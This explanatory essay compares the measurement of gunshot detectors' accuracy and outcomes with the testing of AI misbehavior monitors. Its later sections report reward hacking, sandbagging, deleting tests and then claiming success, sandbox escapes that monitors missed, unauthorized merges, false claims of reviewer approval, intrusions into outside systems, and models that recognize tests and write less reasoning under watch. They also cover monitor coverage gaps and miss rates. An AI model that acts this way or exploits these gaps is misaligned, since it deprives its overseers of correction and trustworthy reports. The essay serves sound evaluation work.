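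Correcting a judge's errors may not give a more precise estimate than spending the same human effort on grading answers directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, and found that correction was more precise than direct grading for none of them, though it was for one judge on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed 85 percent for correction to be more precise, even if half the answers are correct. If only 5 percent of cases are positive, both have to exceed about 96 percent. Kohli reports a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

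Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a failure rate is above some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts the approach to that question. It uses a small set of human labels to calculate how many failures an imperfect judge may report before the model should fail the test.

### What a city could run

A latent class model that treats a city's alerts, 911 calls and recovered casings as three tests needs data on all eight combinations of results. Police look for casings only after an alert or a call, so the records lack the two combinations with neither. Walter studied this kind of problem in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, where only people with a positive result on at least one test have a confirming examination. Capture-recapture also works with such records. But long bursts of gunfire tend to show up in all three sources, so any method that treats the sources as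 independent would probably make the detector look better than it is.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can estimate a gunshot detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real gunfire, by treating the police search as the test. The city would first have to measure how often searches find evidence after gunfire known from another source, and the result would be a range. The correction can't yet estimate the share of all sounds that are gunfire, because nobody has measured the false positive rate on ordinary city noise precisely enough.

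Prediction-powered inference would suit the alerts well because the recordings exist, software can label all of them, and experts would need to hear only a few hundred. The city could even use the company's own software, since the experts' labels would correct for its bias. The company would have to hand over the recordings, and the experts should not know how the company's reviewers had labeled them.

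Estimating recall also requires a random sample of the sounds the system ignored. In the example at the start of this section, estimating recall to within 10 percentage points would take about 2,000 recordings. At a minute each, that is less than a week's work for one listener. These recordings would include only sounds that the company's system had recorded and kept. If Chicago tests several systems on the same streets, it could draw a sample from each combination of results, such as sounds that one system reported and the others ignored. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg-Greenes correction to three screening tests in this way.

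The city would also have to test the listeners by mixing in recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks. If a listener mistakes one harmless sound in a hundred for gunfire, about half the detector misses they report would be false. A second expert could review every supposed miss and remove many of these errors, but not when a firework sounds like a gunshot to both of them.

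## Can measured outcomes stand in for error rates?

Measuring error rates takes staged gunfire, expert listeners and a cooperative company, so a police department may reasonably ask whether it needs those rates. When New York's auditors criticized the confirmation rate, the police answered that the system gets officers to possible shootings sooner, helping victims and protecting officers. SoundThinking's *The Impact of ShotSpotter® Technology* proposes looking at total shootings, victims saved and evidence recovered. In the guide for police departments, Mares points out that an accurate system is not necessarily effective, and calls a reduction in gun violence the most reasonable benchmark.

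If a detector reliably prevented a third of a city's shootings, few residents would mind that fireworks set off half its alerts. But most studies have found much smaller benefits or none, and a city can't tell from a disappointing result alone whether the detector performed badly.

### How much sooner do police arrive?

The New York City Comptroller found that in June 2023, officers arrived on average 3 minutes 50 seconds after receiving an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about outdoor shots. This 98-second difference is far smaller than the five-minute difference in public data, which compared alerts with 911 calls about all critical incidents, including burglaries and robberies.

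The police replied that the real advantage is larger, because residents may hesitate for minutes before they call. That objection is fair, though the figure for alerts also omits the 43 seconds between the sound and the alert. In Kansas City, alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first 911 call about the same incident, according to Piza. As a rough correction, if the same were true in New York, officers would arrive about 191 seconds sooner. This estimate applies only to gunfire that somebody reports to 911, because otherwise there is no 911 response to compare.

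Police do not always respond faster to alerts than to residents' calls. In St. Louis, they at first dispatched officers faster to alerts. But after the system expanded in 2013, both dispatch and travel were slower for alerts, according to a summary in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood*.

*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a federally funded evaluation of gunshot detection in Kansas City and Chicago, used GPS records from patrol cars. It timed officers from when their car came within 500 meters of the reported location, so it mainly measured how long they took to find the spot. For gunfire without a victim, Kansas City officers took 267 seconds when responding to an alert and 391 seconds when responding to a call. In Chicago the difference was only 10 seconds. Kansas City officers also parked closer to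 the reported location when responding to an alert, 36 meters away compared with 55 for a call.

None of these measurements requires the alert to be right. If the system mistakes a firecracker for a gunshot and reports the wrong corner, an officer who parks on that corner still counts as responding precisely. New York's average covers 943 alerts, but police confirmed only 122 shootings that month. The city would have to know which alerts were real to work out how often a fast response could have helped anybody.

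Studies of shooting victims avoid this problem. Piza and colleagues describe a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police and ambulances arrived sooner after an alert than after a 911 call, and police drove 36 percent of victims to the hospital when the case began with an alert, compared with 4 percent when it began with a call. The study found no significant difference in deaths, although 627 shootings may be too few to detect a modest one. Because every case had a victim, the comparison leaves out false alerts.

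False alerts take officers' time from other work, and a study that times only responses to gunfire would miss any extra wait for people who call about something else. *The Hidden Costs of Police Technology*, by Emily Blackburn and Dennis Mares in Police Chief Magazine, estimates that St. Louis officers spent more than 1,200 hours a year on alerts. At $75 an hour, that time cost about $25,000 per square mile, on top of the company's annual charge of $65,000 to $90,000.

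### Fewer shootings, more solved cases?

Researchers have looked for effects on gun violence by comparing places with sensors to places without them:

| Place | Comparison | Gun violence | Residents' calls about gunfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | Similar high-crime neighborhoods | No significant change | Down about 25–30% |
| Kansas City | Weighted streets elsewhere in the city | No significant change | Down 22% |
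| Chicago | Weighted streets, for each of ten installation phases | Higher | No change |
| Cincinnati | Area without sensors | Gun assaults down 46% | Down 45% |
| 68 large counties | Counties and years with and without the system | No significant change in gun homicides | Not measured |

In St. Louis, Mares and Blackburn (2021) found no significant reduction in violent crime in any of three study periods (*Acoustic gunshot detection systems*). They chose control neighborhoods with similar rates of gunshot calls and assaults because cities tend to install sensors where violence has recently been high. Violence in such places often falls anyway, and in a simple before-and-after comparison that decline would look like an effect of the sensors.

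In Kansas City, Piza and colleagues gave every street outside the sensor area a weight, chosen so that the weighted streets together had the same history before installation as the covered ones, including 84 fatal shootings. From September 2012 through 2019, the covered area had 107 fatal shootings and the weighted streets had 108. The totals for non-fatal shootings were 389 and 395. These totals are very close, but the data are consistent with anything from a 26 percent fall in fatal shootings to a 31 percent rise.

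In Chicago, an installation phase had on average 15.6 more fatal shootings and 77.5 more non-fatal ones than the comparison predicted. The system is unlikely to have caused this increase. A more plausible explanation is that the comparison failed to capture a local rise in violence. A few phases produced most of the increase, and the fully covered area had about 80 percent of the city's fatal shootings, which left few comparable streets without sensors.

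The most favorable result is from Cincinnati, where Mares compared areas with and without sensors and estimated that gun assaults fell by 46 percent. He had found no effect in St. Louis. In a passage that SoundThinking quotes, he suggests that the police response may explain the difference. If so, the same product can look useless or very effective depending on what officers do with its alerts.

SoundThinking also cites a study of St. Louis County by New York University's Policing Project, which found that assaults fell by about 30 percent relative to comparable areas. *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law* notes that the Policing Project receives funding from the company. This funding is a reason to want a replication, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

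The county study by Doucette and colleagues (2021) covered 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides, murder arrests or weapons arrests. SoundThinking objects that sensors cover only a small part of most counties, such as 3.1 percent of St. Louis County. The objection is sound, although the share of land covered overstates the problem. Kansas City's sensors covered about 1 percent of the city's land but 16 percent of its fatal shootings. Even there, a 20 percent fall in fatal shootings within the covered area would lower the citywide total by only 3 percent, which would be very hard to detect.

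The evidence on investigations is mixed. Kansas City police entered 30 percent more ballistic evidence from the covered area into a national database than the comparison predicted, but the increase was almost as large in the surrounding quarter mile. Piza and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that spread beyond the sensors, but something else may have increased evidence collection in that part of the city. In Chicago, the odds that police recovered a gun after a fatal shooting were 45 percent higher in covered areas.

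Neither city solved significantly more shootings. However, the estimate for fatal shootings in Kansas City rests on only 109 cases in the covered area, and it is consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of solving a case to two and a half times the odds. In St. Louis, Blackburn and Mares could uniquely link only 13 arrests to more than 19,000 alerts. SoundThinking replies that arrests at the scene are a poor measure because shooters seldom wait for the police. That is reasonable, and it makes a low number of arrests weak evidence of false alerts.

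### What a null result leaves open

For an alert to prevent a shooting, the detector has to recognize gunfire, police have to learn something they would not have learned from a caller, and their response has to change what happens next. Even a perfect detector would prevent no shootings if shooters always left before officers arrived and never feared being caught later.

A city that sees no benefit therefore needs to know which step failed, but different failures could produce the same crime statistics. If the detector misses most gunfire, a better product might help. If officers have stopped hurrying because most alerts are false, stricter review might help. If the alerts are right and officers respond quickly but too late to matter, the city should probably spend the money on something else.

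SoundThinking uses outcomes to judge the accuracy of a competitor's product. Researchers in Philadelphia put the competitor's sensors at 17 camera sites and left 17 others without them. Over eight months, police responses to gunshot reports near the sensors rose by 259 percent, with no significant increase in confirmed gun crimes. SoundThinking says the product had a high false positive rate and was ineffective. It may have other evidence that the rate was high, but the trial's outcome would be the same if the extra alerts had been real shots that left no trace, which is how SoundThinking explains its own unconfirmed alerts.

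Comparing products by outcomes is also slow. Suppose a city has 1,000 incidents of gunfire and 100 gun deaths a year, and police save one life for every 100 incidents that a detector reports. Police would save nine people a year with a detector that has 90 percent recall, leaving 91 deaths, and six with one that has 60 percent recall, leaving 94. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 10 up or down. Telling the two detectors apart from deaths would therefore take about 80 years of records from each of two otherwise identical cities, while a staged test could do it with about 40 shots per detector.

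If the second detector also sent 2,000 false alerts a year, its count of lives saved would still be six. Somebody would have to count the extra patrols separately, along with any stops of people who happened to be near a false alert.

### When residents stop calling

Installing a detector can also change the records that a city would use to judge it. Blackburn and Mares estimate in Police Chief Magazine that after St. Louis installed its sensors, residents of the covered neighborhoods made about 25 percent fewer calls about gunfire. When the city switched the system off for four months in 2016 to save money, calls returned to their earlier level.

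Fewer calls could mean less gunfire, but in Kansas City, calls about gunfire fell by 22 percent while gun assaults and robberies hardly changed. The margin of error for those crimes excludes a fall of more than about 10 percent. Cincinnati's 45 percent drop in calls is therefore ambiguous, and the drop in gun assaults there is much better evidence.

Blackburn and Mares offer two explanations. Residents may wait before calling and decide not to bother once they see a patrol car, or they may assume that the system has already told the police everything. The difference matters for measuring missed gunfire. In this invented example, residents would normally phone in 400 shootings, of which the detector catches 240, and the detector sends 500 alerts in all. Installation then reduces calls by a quarter:

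| Why residents call less | Calls about detected shots | Calls about missed shots | Recall estimated from calls | Score under New York's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in calling | 240 | 160 | 60% | 76% |
| They rely on the system | 180 | 120 | 60% | 81% |
| They see a patrol car | 140 | 160 | 47% | 76% |

If residents rely on the system, they report fewer of its misses, so its contract score rises even though it detects no more gunfire. If they still report misses but don't call when police have already arrived, the score stays the same, but estimated recall is too low.

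The shutdown doesn't settle which explanation is right. Residents who hadn't heard about it had no reason to stop relying on the system, but they could see that fewer patrol cars were coming, which favors the patrol-car explanation. However, as in Durham, many residents probably call before a patrol car could arrive.

The lost calls may also have contained useful information. In St. Louis, 100 calls about gunfire led police to 7.6 verified crimes, compared with 0.9 for 100 alerts. Blackburn and Mares calculate that police in the covered neighborhoods went from verifying 281 crimes a year to 243, even though they answered many more reports. But Blackburn and Mares assume that the roughly 900 calls lost each year would have led to verified crimes at the same rate as the rest. Residents may well have stopped calling mainly about less serious gunfire. If the lost calls would have led to fewer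 than about 3.4 verified crimes per 100, the alerts led to more verified crimes than the lost calls would have.

A detector can also increase the number of recorded shootings, even if the amount of gunfire stays the same, by leading officers to shell casings they would not otherwise have found. Counts of people with gunshot wounds are less affected, because most victims go to a hospital whether or not anyone reports the shot.

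A city could keep a new system from affecting its records by running it silently for several months before sending police any alerts. The company would log what it would have reported, and officers would respond only to calls, as before. Residents would not see patrol cars responding to alerts, and if the city did not announce the start date, they would have little reason to rely on the system. The city could then compare the log with confirmed shootings that residents had phoned in. Police would have no less information during this period than before the city bought the system, although supporters might object that they were ignoring real alerts.

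## How are AI misbehavior monitors tested now?

AI developers now let agents work on long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. Nobody has time to review everything the agents do, so developers run monitors that read the logs and flag suspected misbehavior. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from the safety lab Apollo Research, says these monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents they use internally. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

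### What the monitors read

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. It deleted one that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. The deletion was recorded in the log of its actions, and the agent had mentioned it in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while it works. A monitor that read only the agent's final claim would have had no evidence of the deletion.

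*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. Other monitors read the activations of the agent's model, which are large arrays of numbers the model produces as it runs. An activation probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize patterns in these numbers, such as those that tend to accompany deception. It takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations.

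Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model score written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. But the study involved no misbehavior, so it gives no counts of correct flags, false flags, misses or harmless cases left alone. A model could also write a complete, readable argument for an answer it had reached some other way. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a complement to tests in which models try to evade a monitor.

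*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, recommended that researchers measure how well models can reason without writing anything down. AISI has since done so with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without showing its work, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. The results make a blank chain of thought weaker evidence than before that a model is behaving well, but they don't show how much misbehavior goes unwritten, because solving an equation is different from planning to deceive somebody.

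Developers have noticed the same trend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google DeepMind reported a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

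This makes monitors that read activations more attractive. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them. They are hard to test partly because nobody can read raw activations the way a person can read a log and form an opinion about what the agent did. Testers usually check these monitors against labels based on the agent's actions and written reasoning, but such labels may be missing in the cases where the monitors would be most useful.

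### Who checks the flags?

Flags need to be checked, and another model often does this before a person does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. These layers leave people with much less to read, but any layer that can dismiss a case can also dismiss real misbehavior. If each of the four forwarded 90 percent of real misbehavior, and their errors were independent, people would see about 66 percent of it. They would have no record of any disagreement over the rest unless someone reviewed the dismissed cases.

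An investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, shows why people leave so much of the checking to AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 to have AI models analyze the material.

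METR's investigators warned that these models may have made errors that nobody caught. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is a serious weakness because an agent that has done something wrong may have written a plausible excuse. A second model with the same weakness would be a poor check on the first. Developers also often build monitors from their own models, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model judges others from the same company too leniently.

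### Tests on transcripts with labels

Testers need transcripts whose labels they trust to measure both kinds of error. METR's MALT collection contains transcripts of leading models working on METR's benchmark tasks. People read some of the transcripts and labeled the misbehavior, and in October 2025 METR published a test of how well AI monitors could find the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later with two of the original monitors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra.

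The tests covered reward hacking, which is cheating to get a better score, and sandbagging, which is deliberately hiding an ability. In one log of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved a programming problem, but it rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Testers typically produce examples of sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task, then cutting the instruction out of the model's written reasoning.

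Testers can choose how suspicious a transcript has to look before a monitor flags it. When they set this threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 percent, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the work, reports recall of about 98 percent for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71 to 81 percent for sandbagging.

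This test can count correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct clearances, because the collection contains both misbehavior and harmless work and people have labeled each transcript. The sandbagging result is the weaker of the two, because a model that follows an instruction to fail may leave different traces from one that hides an ability without being told to, and editing the transcript could also leave traces.

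OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40 percent. With 98 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, that would correspond to misbehavior in about one transcript in 30. The same monitor would do much worse where misbehavior is rarer:

| Misbehavior | Correct flags per 100,000 transcripts | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 3,267 | 4,833 | 40% |
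| 1 in 50 | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is on average. However, estimates of rare misbehavior can be far off. If 2 percent of transcripts contain misbehavior, this monitor flags 6.9 percent, more than three times the true share. The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for that, but only if the false positive rate is known precisely. An analyst who assumed a rate of 4 percent instead of 5 would estimate that 3 percent of transcripts contain misbehavior, and one who assumed 6 percent would estimate 0.9 percent. The method is more reliable for common misbehavior, or for comparing two versions of an agent when the monitor is equally likely to err on both.

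The error rates also depend on the people who label the transcripts. Suppose they read 1,000 transcripts and miss 10 real cases of reward hacking. If the monitor flags all 10, the test counts them as false positives, which adds about one percentage point to the measured false positive rate. If the monitor also misses a case, the test counts it as harmless work that the monitor correctly ignored. Having two people label the same transcripts separately would reveal some of these mistakes, but not the ones they both make.

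Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have worked, but they wanted to keep METR's prompt nearly unchanged, so they left both models out. That is sensible for a comparison, but in live use every refusal would leave a session unchecked.

### Staged misbehavior and real sessions

Developers often have no real examples of the most harmful behavior, so they fabricate transcripts in which an agent does damage and check whether the monitor flags them. OpenAI has a similar test, in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor performed perfectly, missing none of the attempts, though OpenAI acknowledged that the task is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. The test measures correct flags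 and misses for only one kind of sabotage. By the rule of three, even 100 independent attempts without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 3 percent.

How testers make their examples can matter more than how many they make. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed from 0.2 to 23 percent of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

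Readers could easily mistake a result from another AISI test for a miss rate. Researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read only the models' actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without a flag. The share was below 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

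Out of 100 episodes, the agents attempted to escape in 36, and about 16 of those attempts succeeded without the monitor catching them. The other 20 failed, were flagged, or both. The monitor therefore missed somewhere between 45 percent of the successful escapes, if all 36 attempts succeeded, and 100 percent, if only the 16 did. The rise from the earlier models could mean that agents are better at escaping, harder to notice, or both. The figure doesn't include a false positive rate, and it comes from a version with its safeguards switched off. AISI found that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and it still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

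Real sessions avoid the problem of invented misbehavior, but they come with no record of which ones contain misbehavior. Zhang and colleagues at the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 sessions in which people had used coding agents for their own work, some from a public collection and some from Transluce itself. About 2 percent contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of exaggerating success. In some of them, agents added changes to the main version of a program without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

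Two percent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions for each behavior. With that many, chance is a minor concern, but labeling errors could matter a great deal. If the procedure wrongly flagged one harmless session in a hundred, about half of the 170 would be errors. The count therefore includes both correct and false flags, and without a separate check of the unflagged sessions, it can't be used to estimate how many cases the procedure missed. Whether a case is severe is also a matter of judgment.

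### What OpenAI reports about live monitoring

OpenAI described its monitoring of internal coding agents in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. The monitor had access to the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, the commands the agent ran and their output. It assigned suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people investigated the more serious ones.

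Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's work on a task. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which is meant for behavior such as sustained scheming. About 1,000 reached moderate severity, many from OpenAI staff testing the system.

Counting each conversation as one trajectory, these numbers imply a false positive rate of at most about 0.01 percent for moderate flags, even if there were only 10 million trajectories and all 1,000 flags were wrong. A monitor with Hall and Thompson's 5 percent rate would have produced about 500,000 false flags from the same traffic, or more than 3,000 a day. OpenAI's monitor was evidently much more selective, at least when assigning moderate severity. Its recall could therefore be much lower than the figures from the MALT test, because a monitor that flags fewer harmless sessions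 usually misses more harmful ones.

The ceiling does not measure precision. The 1,000 flags include both correct and false ones, and IT Brief UK does not report how many the investigators upheld. The staged cases are real tests of the monitor, but counting them as misbehavior found in ordinary work would make both the misbehavior and the monitor's successes look more common than they were.

A small number of flags is not good evidence that little went wrong, because the monitor may have missed many cases. If severe misbehavior were as common at OpenAI as in Zhang's sample, 10 million trajectories would contain about 200,000 cases of each kind, and 1,000 flags would be at most 0.5% of either. This is a poor estimate of recall, since the agents, the tasks and the meaning of "severe" all differ, and OpenAI's monitor may have rated many such cases as less severe.

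As one check on misses, OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is encouraging, and the reports independently confirm some of the monitor's flags. But employees are most likely to report obvious misbehavior, which is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. Even if the reported cases were typical, flagging all of thirty would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 10 percent.

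OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure the false negative rate on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. It still valued the monitor, which can reveal fixable problems even when its recall is unknown. In one case, an agent that met an "access denied" error tried several ways around it before giving up and complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent.

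### How much traffic the monitors cover

A monitor misses any misbehavior in traffic it doesn't read. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 percent of its traffic was outside the coding monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check that summer. Two employees of AI safety organizations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks studying the company's monitoring. They could read its code, the monitors' instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work the monitors covered.

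They estimated that the system read roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). That leaves roughly 6 to 25 percent unread, at least 60 times the figure OpenAI reported in March. Both figures could be right, because the March figure covered coding agents in standard internal use, while the later estimate covers internal agent traffic in general, and the amount and type of traffic may have changed in between. The estimate describes the system as it was on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may have improved since.

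Coverage limits a monitor's overall recall. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the misbehavior in the sessions it reads, and misbehavior is equally common in the sessions it doesn't read, then 75 percent coverage gives an overall recall of 68 percent, and 94 percent coverage gives 85 percent. Custom setups might well be riskier than standard ones, in which case overall recall would be lower. A coverage estimate shows how many sessions are missing from all four boxes, but it can't fill any of the boxes by itself.

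monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test such claims one at a time. The first claim is that monitors cover every internal use of agents, the second is that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment, and the third is that people can trust the monitors themselves. Testing these separately is sensible because a developer could truthfully report 99.9 percent coverage by a monitor that catches very little.

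By October, OpenAI listed three ways to check its monitors: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents can show whether a new monitor would have caught past misbehavior, but someone had to discover that misbehavior first. An audit of traffic could also measure misses, but only if it included a random sample of the sessions that no layer had flagged.

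### Models that suspect a test

Models may also detect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of episodes in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

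A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and neither proves that the model behaved differently. The same count for ordinary sessions is needed to show whether the thought distinguishes tests from real work. If Mythos 5.2 also considered the possibility in 96 percent of ordinary sessions, the thought would not help tell the two apart.

A high rate makes the effect on behavior hard to measure, because there are few episodes in which the model didn't raise the possibility to compare with the rest. Out of 500 episodes, there would be only about 20, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Those 20 might also be unusual in other ways, perhaps because the task was easier and called for less reasoning.

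If suspecting a test only makes a model misbehave less often, testers collect fewer cases, but the monitor's measured recall could still be right. The measurement is more likely to be wrong if the model changes how it misbehaves or what it writes down. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. A test that tells agents about the monitor could therefore understate its recall on agents that don't know about it. A test could overstate recall if agents concealed less in it than in real work.

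AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to give their tests realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment among the company's methods, along with monitoring during training and internal use. Recorded transcripts avoid part of the problem, because an agent that suspects a test can't change what it has already done. The MALT transcripts have only part of this advantage, because they record agents working on benchmark tasks, which some of the agents may have recognized as tests. Transcripts of real work are better in this respect, but someone has to decide which ones contain misbehavior.

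## Which lessons carry over to AI monitors?

An AI developer measuring how well its monitor works on real sessions is in much the same position as a city with gunshot detectors. It has a list of flags, reviewers' opinions on the flags they opened, and very little information about everything else. Unlike the city, it also has a written record of what its agents did and a list of the sessions that the monitor did not flag.

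### Five problems that both have

SoundThinking's 97 percent figure counts an alert as correct unless a police department complains and the company agrees. An AI developer could produce a similarly flattering figure for its monitor. Suppose the monitor raises 2,000 flags, and staff read 200 of them and reject 100. The developer could report that staff overturned 5 percent of flags, although half of the flags they read were wrong. Unflagged sessions are a bigger risk, because a developer may be tempted to count a session as harmless when nobody has complained about it.

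New York's contract score rises with every alert, even false ones. A developer has the same problem if it judges a monitor by the share of known incidents it flagged, because a monitor that flagged every session would score 100 percent. OpenAI's statement that its monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported is such a score, so it means little without the total number of flags.

But the incentives differ. The gunshot company sells reports of gunfire, and the New York City Comptroller thought this encouraged it to send too many. An AI developer monitors its own product, and every flag its reviewers uphold is evidence that the product misbehaves. Developers are therefore likely to flag too little and dismiss too many flags.

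Police don't confirm most gunshot alerts. The company interprets the unconfirmed ones as gunfire that left no trace, and its critics interpret them as false alarms. People who review an AI monitor's flags will also have undecided cases, such as an agent that ran a command outside its instructions without giving a reason. A developer that files these cases under "not upheld" makes its agents look better behaved than the evidence shows, and a critic who counts every flag as misbehavior makes them look worse.

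Misses are discovered mostly by luck. Police hear of a missed shot if it hits somebody or a resident calls, and a developer hears of missed misbehavior if an employee notices a deleted file or another company traces an intrusion. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These disclosures are valuable, but they cover only the incidents that somebody discovered.

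The fifth problem, that the maker rules on its own errors, is worse for AI. The gunshot company decides whether a complaint is valid, but the police keep their own records, which New York's auditors could use to contradict the company. An AI developer often stores the logs, employs the people who make the final decision, and builds the agent, the monitor and the model that reviews the flags. When the developer uses the agents internally, nobody else has records that could contradict it.

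### What a developer can do that a city can't

Shell casings can disappear within minutes, and New York's sensors record over their audio after a day. But a developer can keep an agent's log for years and give it to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. The developer can also run next year's monitor on this year's sessions to find cases that the old monitor missed. The log might show that an agent ran a script, but not what the script did to a file that no longer exists, so developers should also save copies of the files that agents change.

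A developer can draw unflagged sessions at random, which fills the row that was empty in Durham's table. The developer still has to decide whether to count errors by session or by action, because the same monitor can look far better under one count than the other. If each session contains 500 actions, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless session in a hundred may wrongly flag only one action in 50,000.

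Planting known cases is also much easier with AI monitors than with gunshot detectors. Testers can slip transcripts of known misbehavior into the monitor's queue, as airports do with pictures of weapons, without firing a gun or holding back a patrol car. If the planted cases go through every layer of review, they also test the people and models that check the flags. But the results cover only the kinds of misbehavior that the testers thought to plant.

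Some of these advantages could shrink as monitoring gets faster. IT Brief UK reports that shorter delays could eventually let OpenAI's monitor check actions before they happen. This could prevent damage, but a blocked action leaves no result to examine, so reviewers would find it harder to tell whether the monitor was right to block it. A developer could let such actions go ahead in a small random share of low-risk sessions and review them afterward.

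### Where AI monitors are harder to measure

Somebody either fired a gun or didn't, even if nobody can find out which. Reviewers of an AI agent can know everything it did and still disagree about whether it misbehaved, because the answer depends on what it was trying to do. Suppose two reviewers each uphold 300 of 2,000 flags, but only 200 flags are upheld by both. Precision is 10 percent if a flag needs both votes to count as correct and 20 percent if it needs one.

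Reviewers can reduce this disagreement by recording facts before judgments. If an agent deleted a test, they would first record whether it had permission to do so and whether it told the user, then whether they consider the deletion cheating. They are likely to agree more often on the facts than on the judgment. A reader who defines cheating differently could use the recorded facts to recalculate the error rates without rereading the logs.

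Serious misbehavior may also be much rarer among sessions than gunfire is among loud bangs. Zhang's figure of about 2 percent for severe evasion of oversight suggests that some kinds are common enough to count. But developers care most about deliberate sabotage and AIs escaping their developers' control, and they may have no confirmed example of either in ordinary work.

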